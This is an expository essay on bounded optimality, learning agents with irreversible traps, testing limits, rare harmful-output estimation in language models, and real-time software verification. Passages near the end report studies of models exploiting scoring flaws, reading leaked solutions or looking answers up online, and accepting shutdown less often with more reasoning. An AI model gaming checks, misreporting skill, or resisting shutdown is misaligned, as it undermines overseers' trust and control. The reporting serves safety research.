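Kosoy illustrates this with two environments, each containing a trap like the one that followed a first move of "left". In one, starting with action A leads to a reward of −1 on every later step, and starting with B leads to +1. In the other, the results are reversed. If the agent starts with A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is 2pT in the first environment and 2(1 − p)T in the second. The larger of these is at least T, so no agent has a regret bound that grows more slowly than T in both.

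In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They point out that most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone regularly resets the agent to a starting state. Neither assumption holds for a robotic car after a crash.

A weaker standard, *asymptotic optimality*, requires that in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it can still achieve from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard because nothing it could do there would be better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent called Inq meets it too, if Inq looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more.

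Cohen and colleagues prove that even this weak standard, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. Suppose an agent has driven off a bridge a few times, survived, and decided never to do so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the next drive off the bridge. The agent would fall short forever in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying everything. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, the chance that it is destroyed within 500 attempts is 99.3%.

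Their theorem covers any event, provided that the real environment doesn't offer almost the maximum reward forever. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses every recognisable chance to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

The proof relies on the agent treating every computable environment as a real possibility. An engineer can rule out worlds where driving off a bridge brings lasting happiness, and has no reason to build an agent that must test whether it does. The theorem is a good argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it does not show that all learning agents destroy themselves. Bounded optimality doesn't require such exploration, because the designer's distribution already fixes how likely each environment is. But if that distribution gives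 Kosoy's two environments equal probability, the best program still ends up in the bad state half the time.

### Safe actions, supervisors and caution

One way to avoid traps is to start with actions that the designer knows to be safe and add new ones cautiously, for example only if the agent will probably be able to return to where it was. But it is difficult to know enough at the start. Two methods discussed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) guarantee that the agent satisfies safety constraints it doesn't know at first, but they assume a safe policy known from the beginning, regular resets, and an agent that can observe how unsafe each of its actions was. An agent that keeps to safe actions may also never discover a much better action.

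A supervisor can supply the missing knowledge. In a 2019 method by Kosoy, the agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the supervisor take it there. If the supervisor never acts unsafely and sometimes picks the best action, the agent's average regret tends to zero. However, the bound on the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of states, so the bound is of little use when no state occurs twice.

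Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that works in any computable environment. It hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. But Mentee updates its beliefs over all computable environments, so a real machine can only approximate it, as with AIXI.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace these calculations with a measure of similarity. They assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, so their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike those it has already asked about. They score each round by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiply the scores together, which is much stricter than averaging them. An agent with a 99.999% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 0.005% chance of avoiding it for a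 million rounds.

They first prove that any agent that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds will, in some cases, almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

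The 2025 paper extends this guarantee to agents that also have to earn rewards, but the guarantee improves slowly with time. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret bound over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Cutting the bound on average regret by a factor of ten therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. Asking for help also takes time, so it involves the same trade-off as the safety check. Unless the machine forces a program to ask, the program that is best on average will skip any question whose expected benefit is smaller than what the program expects to lose by waiting.

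Without a supervisor, an agent can still be cautious by weighing the risks with Bayes' rule. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failure at step 100, trying again would lower it to 0.46 or less, so the agent never explores again. This seems sensible, but it depends entirely on the prior. With a different prior, the agent might stop too early or enter a state it can't recover from.

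Careful planning around traps is also intractable, even for a modest number of small, deterministic environments, as Kosoy notes. For example, an agent might move through a one-way corridor with n doors, choosing "true" or "false" at each. The right choice at certain doors lets it out, but if it reaches the end, it falls into a pit. Each possible corridor corresponds to one clause of a 3-SAT formula, and the agent escapes if one of its choices makes that clause true.

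The agent knows the formula but not which clause describes its corridor, and it learns nothing that could change its plan until it escapes. Like the controller without memory, it has to choose one list of truth values, so finding the best plan is NP-hard for the same reason. If the agent could walk back to the start, the problem would be easy, because it could choose "true" at every door on the first trip and "false" on the second.

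### How much can testing show?

All these remedies require some knowledge of how often a program fails. If it fails with probability p in each trial, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability is about 5% when p is 3/n, so n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

To show that disasters happen less than once in ten million episodes, a tester needs about 30 million episodes without one, which takes nine and a half years at ten seconds per episode. A shorter test is not much use, because the program that skips the safety check has a 90% chance of passing a test of a million episodes.

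Safety-critical systems often must meet much stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliners. They calculate that if a program has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the program would first have to do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

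Butler and Finelli (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. A single failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Fast simulation helps only if the program rarely has to act. If the program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.14 million years of operation can be simulated in 16 days. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so simulating it at that speed would be no faster than running it in real time.

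Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults show up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing for almost twelve times as long increased the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold, from 289 time units after 6,380 units of testing to 1,054 after 74,364.

Combining several checks looks more promising, but their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they were, two checks that each miss one disaster in a thousand would together miss one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini point out that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the real gain is much smaller. A developer's record doesn't help much either. If ten earlier programs all met the requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

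### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model usually picks each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur 2,500 times a day. Unlike most software, a language model gives testers the probability of every token. Several recent methods use this or other internal information so that testers don't have to wait for failures to occur.

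*Importance sampling* draws answers from an altered model that produces the harmful output more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is a million times more likely than the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a millionth. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights. They tested this on more than 300 rare events, with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training compute included.

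The estimates are still rough. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 samples on the smaller model had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. In the safety-check example, an error that large in the probability of the disaster would put the threshold for D anywhere from about 13,000 to 3.2 million. An altered model can also miss some of the ways the harmful output arises, which usually makes the estimate too low.

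Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and concentrate on answers that seem to be heading towards harm, using the model's internal activations to score how risky each partial answer looks. Suppose the method starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and after a few words ten of them look risky. It can replace these ten with 500 copies that share their total weight, so each copy has a weight of 1/50,000, and thin out the other 990 answers to 500. If five of the risky copies end in harmful answers and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5/50,000, or one in 10,000. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if the risk scores are poor, though a single run may then miss the harmful answers and return zero.

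These two methods study one prompt at a time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst of many prompts is to produce a harmful output. They measure this probability for each test prompt and extend the trend among the most dangerous ones. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the harmful output with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 will produce the harmful output about 1.7% of the time.

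Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. The forecasts depend on users' prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful if attackers adapt.

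Underestimating the probability of a catastrophe is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, and this affects which estimation method is best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways of estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations tended to overestimate. The paper's new method was less biased and usually did better when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to err in the other direction.

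## What happens to the best program when the machine gets faster?

A test or proof about a program usually applies to one machine at one speed. But owners replace their hardware, and users of many language models can choose how much computation the model uses on each question. With more computing power, the best achievable score stays the same or rises. But the program that achieves it may be entirely different, so a safety property proved for the old program may not hold for the new one.

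### The best score cannot fall

Suppose machine M′ is faster than machine M and can imitate it, meaning that for every program l on M, some program l′ on M′ takes the same actions at the same times. Then Agent(l′, M′) = Agent(l, M), so every agent function in Feasible(M) is also in Feasible(M′). Since a program's score depends only on its agent function and the environment, the best score on M′ is at least as high as the best score on M.

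A faster machine can imitate a slower one mostly by waiting. If it is twice as fast, it can alternate between executing one step of the old program and idling for one step. The waiting instructions take up memory, so if the old program already fills the machine, the imitation may be impossible unless the hardware has a slower mode.

The proof covers only the best program, and a particular program can do worse on a faster machine. If a controller raises the barrier at a level crossing after counting to a billion, it will do so sooner on a faster processor, perhaps before the train has passed. Speeding up one component can even make a program finish later, an effect engineers call a timing anomaly.

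### A small speed-up can change the whole program

The three decision rules from earlier examples have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds at speed 1. Russell and Subramanian proved that, with a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is six seconds, a rule that takes t seconds at speed 1 finishes in time if the machine's speed is at least t/6.

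| Machine speed | Best program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | No rule finishes | 0 |
| 0.33 to 0.83 | First rule | 0.2 |
| 0.83 to 1.17 | Second rule | 0.5 |
| Above 1.17 | Third rule | 0.7 |

The best program changes when the machine's speed rises from 1.16 to 1.17, but we can't tell from the scores how differently the new program will behave. If quality is the chance of giving the one correct answer, the second and third rules may give different answers on anywhere from 20% to 80% of tasks.

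A rule can also fail when the machine slows down. If a machine at speed 1 overheats and slows to 0.8, the second rule takes 6.25 seconds and scores nothing, while the first rule would still score 0.2.

The best program can also change abruptly while the best score changes smoothly. Suppose there is no deadline, but each second that passes lowers the score by 0.05. Below speed 0.5, every rule takes so long that the time penalty exceeds the rule's benefit, so the best program runs none of them and scores 0. At speed 0.51, the best program runs the third rule, deliberating for 13.7 seconds and scoring 0.014.

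Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in which the designer divides computing time between problems. A newspaper company receives its orders by midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. Each city has a default route plan, which an anytime algorithm can improve. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. A computer 20% faster would do six hours' work by 5 a.m., so the company would save more overall, but the first two cities would go back to their default routes.

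### When does the best choice change gradually?

Suppose instead that x hours of computing save 2√x in one city and √x in another. The best plan always gives the first city 80% of the computing time. With five hours, the first city gets four and the second gets one. A sixth hour adds 48 minutes for the first city and 12 for the second.

The returns in this example are strictly concave, so each extra minute in a city saves less than the one before, and there is only one best way to divide the time. Claude Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result in optimisation, covers the general case. If the available choices and their values change continuously with computing time, and there is always exactly one best choice, then the best choice changes continuously too.

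The newspaper company's returns are not concave, a pattern that set-up phases produce. Five hours on the third city save at most 2.5, the best result for five hours, and six hours save 4, so the sixth hour adds at least 1.5. If returns diminished from the start, the sixth hour would add at most a sixth of the total, or 0.67.

Programs are also discrete. A designer can move 12 minutes of computing from one city to another, but usually can't change one program gradually into a different one. As the machine speeds up, a second program's score may equal and then exceed that of the program that was best. At the speed where they tie, both are optimal, though they may have nothing else in common.

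### Are good designs stable over a range of machines?

Russell and Subramanian speculate that such changes matter less for asymptotically bounded-optimal designs, which only have to match their rivals when given a machine faster by a constant factor. They expect these designs to stay good over fairly wide ranges of speed, memory and environmental complexity, provided the machine is neither too small nor too powerful. Minor changes in speed or memory significantly alter the best design for a machine that is too small, while a machine that is too powerful can compute the perfectly rational decision.

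This is partly true by definition, because a machine counts as too small if its best design is unstable. The substantive claim is that there is a wide range in between, and nobody has proved it. Sorting is an encouraging example, because merge sort remains a good design for lists of a few dozen items up to billions, although software libraries often use a simple method for shorter lists.

The universal program, which tries longer and longer runs, gives more direct support because its code can stay the same at every speed. For these rules, a faster machine has the same effect as a later deadline. But keeping the code fixed lowers the program's score. For the three rules, it runs the first rule twice and then the third, which takes 11 seconds at speed 1. With a six-second deadline, it scores only 0.2 until the machine reaches speed 1.83, while the best program scores 0.5 from speed 0.83 and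 0.7 from speed 1.17. The universal program's behaviour also changes with speed. At speed 1.83, its answers switch from the first rule's to the third's, so a proof about its behaviour at one speed could fail at another, even with the same code.

Russell and Subramanian expect problems with agents that learn. If the program is too small to hold everything worth learning, it may have no lasting best configuration, and the agent would have to keep rewriting itself as its knowledge became obsolete.

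A comparison of language models shows both stability and change. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the four at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the lead changed more often:

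| Token limit | Best model on GPQA | Correct | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | 51.0% | 50.0% |

The last gap could easily be chance, because there were only 198 questions. Some ranks changed because models ran out of tokens before answering, but a deadline can cut a program off in the same way. A designer choosing one of these four models for a device would first need to know the device's token limit.

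### Several agents can all lose from more computing power

The imitation argument assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does. Other agents may also respond to what the agent is able to do, in which case more computing power can make everyone worse off. The classic example is Neyman's 1985 theorem that limits on memory can make cooperation possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

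Suppose two players play a game for 100 rounds, and both know how many rounds there are. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the last round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Since both will defect then, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For players with unlimited memory, every equilibrium leads to defection in all 100 rounds, and each player gets 100 points in total.

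Now suppose each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that picks its move based on its current state and then changes state according to the other player's move. Orton describes such automata as the main model in early research on bounded rationality, where fewer states represent less ability to process information. A two-state automaton can cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. If both players use it, each gets 300.

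This is an equilibrium if neither player has 100 states. A player can gain only by defecting for the first time in round 100. Defecting in round 99 earns 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice, and defecting earlier earns less. But while the other player keeps cooperating, an automaton receives the same input every round, so if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same moves from then on. To defect first in round 100, it has to pass through 100 different states.

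Neyman's theorem goes much further, since it allows any number of states less than exponential in the number of rounds. The idea is to make each player remember a long pattern of moves, which leaves too few states to count the rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a bounded-optimality result with a limit on memory instead of speed.

If only one player upgrades from two states to 100, it can defect in the last round and get 302, while the other gets 297. If both upgrade to unlimited memory, each gets 100. They could still run the old two-state program, but neither could rely on the other to do so. The small machines didn't have this problem because they couldn't count to 100. The upgrade doesn't always lower payoffs, though, since constant defection is also an equilibrium for small automata, and players who were already defecting would lose nothing.

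### Language models with different reasoning budgets

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* tested models on trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, after adding irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The paper also tested whether models said they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. The models' answers to these hypothetical questions may not predict what they would do.

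Newer studies have looked at models that take actions. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at each of their effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from "high" to "extra high" led it to solve five tasks it had failed before but fail eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each task only once per setting, and in a check with repeated runs, such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance.

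A change in strategy was much clearer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks in which the project's history sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The model still tried to look up answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high, and its success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Much of its apparent skill at that setting may therefore have come from finding the answer.

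Reasoning can also affect how often models exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring. In one test from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and inventing a summary would still earn full marks. Averaged over eight such tests, all six models with adjustable reasoning exploited flaws more often at high effort than at low, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. For every model, more reasoning reduced exploitation in at least one test. With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often as at any other setting. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts with each increase in effort.

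Other studies found the opposite. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models less deceptive and that continued reasoning made them more honest still. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread a harmful request over a long text that the model had to piece together. More reasoning led to safer responses at every text length, though with diminishing gains. Changing the amount of computing per token, rather than the number of tokens, can also affect safety. *SafeDepth* (2026) examined two systems that skip some of a model's layers to save time, and both gave more harmful answers and refused more harmless requests than the original model. More computing therefore does not consistently make a model safer or less safe.

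### Why can a trained model get worse with more computing?

A trained model's score can fall as its budget rises, even though the best possible score can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a version of GPT-5-mini played a game in which it had to eliminate the other players without being caught. High effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches, because the model kept waiting for moments without witnesses while its opponents finished their tasks.

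If a model's drop in score at a larger budget isn't noise, the model isn't bounded-optimal at that budget, because the same hardware could run a program that stops at the smaller budget and scores higher. Training does not rule this out. Developers run one set of weights at many budgets, and training adjusts those weights gradually, with rewards that only approximate what the designer wants. Sun and colleagues point out that developers often create effort settings by penalising long answers in training, and that nothing in this process ensures that a higher setting does at least as well on each task.

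Sun and colleagues also tested a system that resembles the imitation argument. It starts at the lowest effort, keeps the result if it passes a check, and otherwise tries again at the highest effort. For every model and benchmark, the system did at least as well as always using the highest effort. It needs a reliable external check, which many applications lack.

These findings therefore have little bearing on Russell and Subramanian's conjecture, which is about the best designs, but they show that a test at one budget may not predict behaviour at another. The name of an effort setting can also be a poor guide to how much computing a model uses. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two open-weight models used tokens in almost the same pattern across six tasks at low, medium and high effort. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that when models reasoned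 for longer, more of their error came from variation between runs and less from consistent mistakes. Giving the models a larger budget had the opposite effect, slightly reducing the share of error that came from variation.

### Certificates for more than one budget

A proof that a program scores at least v can still hold after an upgrade if the designer keeps the program and makes it act at the same times as before. But the program may no longer be optimal, because the faster machine may be able to run a better one. A designer who switches to the better program also can no longer rely on any safety properties proved for the old one.

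The designer could prove the property again for each budget. In the deadline example, this takes only three proofs, one for each rule, because the best program changes at three speeds. Language models have thousands of possible token budgets, and tests at two of them don't establish what happens at the others.

Larger compute budgets are a particular concern for tests of dangerous abilities. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that tests with a single small budget can increasingly understate what new models can do. They recommend reporting ability as a function of compute. They limited each call to a model to 16,000 reasoning tokens, but each attempt at a task could use 5 to 30 million tokens in total, partly because the system replaced earlier work with summaries and let the model submit many answers. So a certificate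 that limits only the tokens per call doesn't limit how much compute a user can apply to a task.

Alternatively, the designer can require a property to hold at every compute budget. A safety check built into the hardware can ensure this, because the best program on any version of that machine has to pass it. The designer doesn't need to know which program is best. This works only if the check has no gaps. An imperfect check may hold at a small budget and fail at a larger one, where the program has more opportunity to find a way around it.

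Such a requirement can also reduce performance more as machines get faster. Suppose the designer can prove that the first two decision rules are safe but can't prove it for the third. Below speed 1.17, excluding the third rule doesn't change the best score, because that rule would miss the deadline anyway. Above that speed, excluding it lowers the best score from 0.7 to 0.5.

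## What does real-time engineering guarantee about programs on real hardware?

Engineers who build airbags, flight controls and pacemakers already have to show that each program finishes before its deadline on the chip that will run it. In their field, real-time engineering, proofs cover the actual code and its delays, but don't compare that code with other programs. A system is *hard real-time* if a missed deadline counts as a failure.

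### Worst-case execution time

The *worst-case execution time* (WCET) of a program is an upper limit on how long it can take to run on given hardware, over all permitted inputs and machine states. No procedure can find such a limit for every program, because that procedure would solve Turing's halting problem. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Mitra and colleagues, 2008) explains that real-time engineers avoid this by writing only programs that must end, with a limit on how many times each loop can repeat and each function can call itself.

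An analysis tool builds a *control-flow graph* from the machine code. Each node is a block of instructions that always run from first to last, and the arrows show which block can follow which. The tool then looks for loop bounds, which are limits on how many times each loop can run, by tracking the range of values each variable can have. If a counter starts at 0, rises by 1 on each pass and ends the loop at 10, the loop runs at most ten times. If the tool can't find a bound, the programmer has to supply one, and a wrong bound invalidates the result.

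Next, the tool needs a model of the hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching anything else takes much longer. It also has a pipeline, which starts one instruction before the previous one has finished. The tool works out which data will certainly be in the cache at each point and allows for a slow fetch everywhere else. This gives an upper bound on how long each block can take.

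The last step is to find the slowest path through the graph. Suppose a controller processes up to ten sensor readings, and each reading is either normal or suspicious:

| Block | Cycles per run |
|---|---|
| Start | 10 |
| Loop test | 2 |
| Normal reading | 5 |
| Suspicious reading | 20 |
| Finish | 4 |

Let x be the number of normal readings and y the number of suspicious ones. The loop test runs once for each reading and once more to leave the loop, so the tool maximises

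10 + 2(x + y + 1) + 5x + 20y + 4, where x + y ≤ 10

The maximum is 236 cycles, when all ten readings are suspicious. If the program never gives more than three readings the slower treatment, the tool can add the constraint y ≤ 3, which lowers the maximum to 131 cycles.

Now suppose the loop test also reads a value from memory, which takes 30 extra cycles if the value isn't in the cache. If the tool can prove that the value stays in the cache after the first read, the limit is 161 cycles. If it can't, it has to add 30 cycles for each of the 11 loop tests, and the limit is 461. Both limits are safe. But with a deadline of 300 cycles, an engineer using the second limit would reject a program that always finishes in time.

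Maximising a formula over whole numbers is called integer programming, and it is NP-hard. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that a quick search for a nearly slowest path could miss the slowest one and give a limit that is too low. Allowing fractional counts is safe, however, because it can only raise the maximum.

The limit of 161 cycles would hold even if the program misread every sensor, and it doesn't show that the program is the best one for the chip. The limit depends on the hardware model, which is hard to check because manufacturers rarely publish enough detail about their processors. Engineers can find errors in the model by comparing its predictions with measured times, but this can't prove that there are none.

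### Measured times and probabilities

When Wilhelm and colleagues wrote their survey, most of industry simply timed programs on test inputs. The longest time measured in testing is usually shorter than the longest possible time. In the example, suppose each reading has a 1% chance of being suspicious. Three or more suspicious readings then occur about once in 8,800 runs, so 1,000 test runs have an 11% chance of including the 161-cycle case. If they don't include it, the longest measured time is at most 146 cycles.

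A better method is to time each block separately and combine the results with the same formula. This covers paths that no test followed. But a block's time depends on what ran before it, so the result is still too low if the tests never put the processor in its slowest state for that block.

Probabilistic methods fit a statistical curve to the longest measured running times and extend it to estimate, for example, a time that the program exceeds in only one run in a billion. Some designs make this more reliable by having the cache choose at random which data to discard, so that unlucky memory layouts show up in tests in proportion to their probability. The estimate still has the usual statistical limits of testing, and it assumes that the tests resemble real use. If an emergency routine takes 10,000 cycles and no test triggers it, the measurements will not include that delay.

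Engineers still use both static analysis and measurement to find a program's worst-case execution time, and *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* bases the choice between them on the processor. Engineers can prove an upper limit on that time for a simple chip, but for a fast modern one they can often only estimate it.

### Several tasks on one processor

Most processors run several tasks, so each task may also have to wait for others. A set of tasks is *schedulable* if all of them always meet their deadlines. In 1973 Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, gave a simple test for tasks that repeat at regular intervals. Task i needs at most C_i of processor time in every period T_i and has to finish before its next period begins. The processor always runs the waiting task with the shortest period, interrupting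 others if necessary. All n tasks meet their deadlines if

Σ C_i/T_i ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

The left-hand side is the *utilisation*, the share of processor time that the tasks need. The limit is 83% for two tasks, 78% for three and about 69% for a large number.

Suppose one task needs 4 ms of processor time in every 10 ms and another needs 6 ms in every 14 ms. The first runs from 0 to 4 ms, and the second runs from 4 to 10 ms, finishing just as the first starts again. If the second needed 6.1 ms, it would have to wait until 14 ms to continue and would miss its deadline. With the original 6 ms, the schedule is barely feasible and utilisation is 82.9%.

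In the general pattern, two tasks have periods of 1 and 1 + f and running times of f and 1 − f. These tasks only just fit, and their utilisation is f + (1 − f)/(1 + f). The utilisation is lowest when f = √2 − 1, which gives the 83% limit.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Two tasks with periods of 10 and 20 ms can use the whole processor without missing a deadline. A more precise test calculates each task's response time R, the longest it can take to finish, including interruptions. For the 6 ms task, R = 6 + 4 × ⌈R/10⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The smallest solution is 10 ms, which is within the 14 ms deadline.

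Liu and Layland also proved that if any fixed order of priorities meets all the deadlines, the shortest-period-first order does too. Another rule, which runs whichever waiting task has the earliest deadline, can use 100% of the processor without missing a deadline. In the example, it would let the 6.1 ms task finish before restarting the other one. These are optimality theorems, but only about whether tasks finish on time. They also assume a single processor, independent tasks and no delay when switching between them.

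Proofs for more realistic systems can be wrong. In 2007 Robert Davis and colleagues showed that a standard analysis of CAN, a network that connects the controllers in cars, could pass sets of messages that miss their deadlines. The analysis dated from 1994, and commercial tools used it. The Prosa project reduces this risk by writing schedulability proofs that a computer can check. Writing these proofs takes a lot of time and expertise, so *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of language-model agents to help.

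### When a faster step delays the whole

In 1966 Ronald Graham showed that speeding up every part of a job can make the whole job take longer. In Graham's example, three processors share a list of nine tasks, and whenever a processor is free, it takes the first task on the list that is ready. The tasks take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 minutes. The ninth can't start until the first has finished, and the fifth to eighth must wait for the fourth. The whole job takes 12 minutes.

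If every task takes one minute less, the total rises to 13 minutes. In the original version, the first task ends while the fifth to eighth are still waiting, so the long ninth task starts at minute 3. In the faster version, the first and fourth tasks end together at minute 2. The fifth, sixth and seventh tasks then occupy all three processors, and the ninth can't start until minute 5. Adding a fourth processor to the original version raises the total to 15 minutes.

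Thomas Lundqvist and Per Stenström showed in 1999 that similar *timing anomalies* occur inside a single processor. Wilhelm and colleagues describe one on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which predicts the outcome of a condition and fetches instructions accordingly. If the current instruction is already in the cache, the processor has time to act on a wrong prediction and fill part of the cache with useless instructions. A slow fetch would have prevented this, and the program would have finished sooner. A tool therefore can't assume that the slowest result for each instruction leads to the slowest run. Where several results are possible, it may have to follow all of them, which takes far more computation.

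One remedy is to build simpler processors. Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues studied a design called SIC in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* (2025). SIC doesn't guess the outcome of conditions, and it handles memory requests in program order. They proved that on SIC, completing one step faster can't delay the whole program. But they found that a short delay can still grow into a longer one, which makes it unsafe to analyse parts of the system separately and add up their times.

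Such processors are usually slower on average, but real-time engineers may choose one because they can prove more about it. In bounded optimality, by contrast, the designer is given the machine and looks for the best program to run on it.

### Multicore processors and GPUs

The cores of a multicore processor run programs at the same time but usually share memory and parts of the cache, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another even if they exchange no data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), which covers software and hardware on aircraft at the three most demanding of five assurance levels. If the manufacturer has verified that no program can use more than its share of time, memory and other resources, it may determine each program's WCET separately. Otherwise it must determine the WCET by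 analysis and confirm it by testing on the actual chip with all the software running. Manufacturers may propose another equally safe method.

Ruiz's *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* describes software designed for such rules. Each task always runs on the same core, so engineers can still use the single-core tests. Cores that need the same data take turns in order of arrival. With n cores, the longest wait is n − 1 times the duration of the longest use of that data. If there are four cores and the longest use takes 5 microseconds, a core waits at most 15 microseconds.

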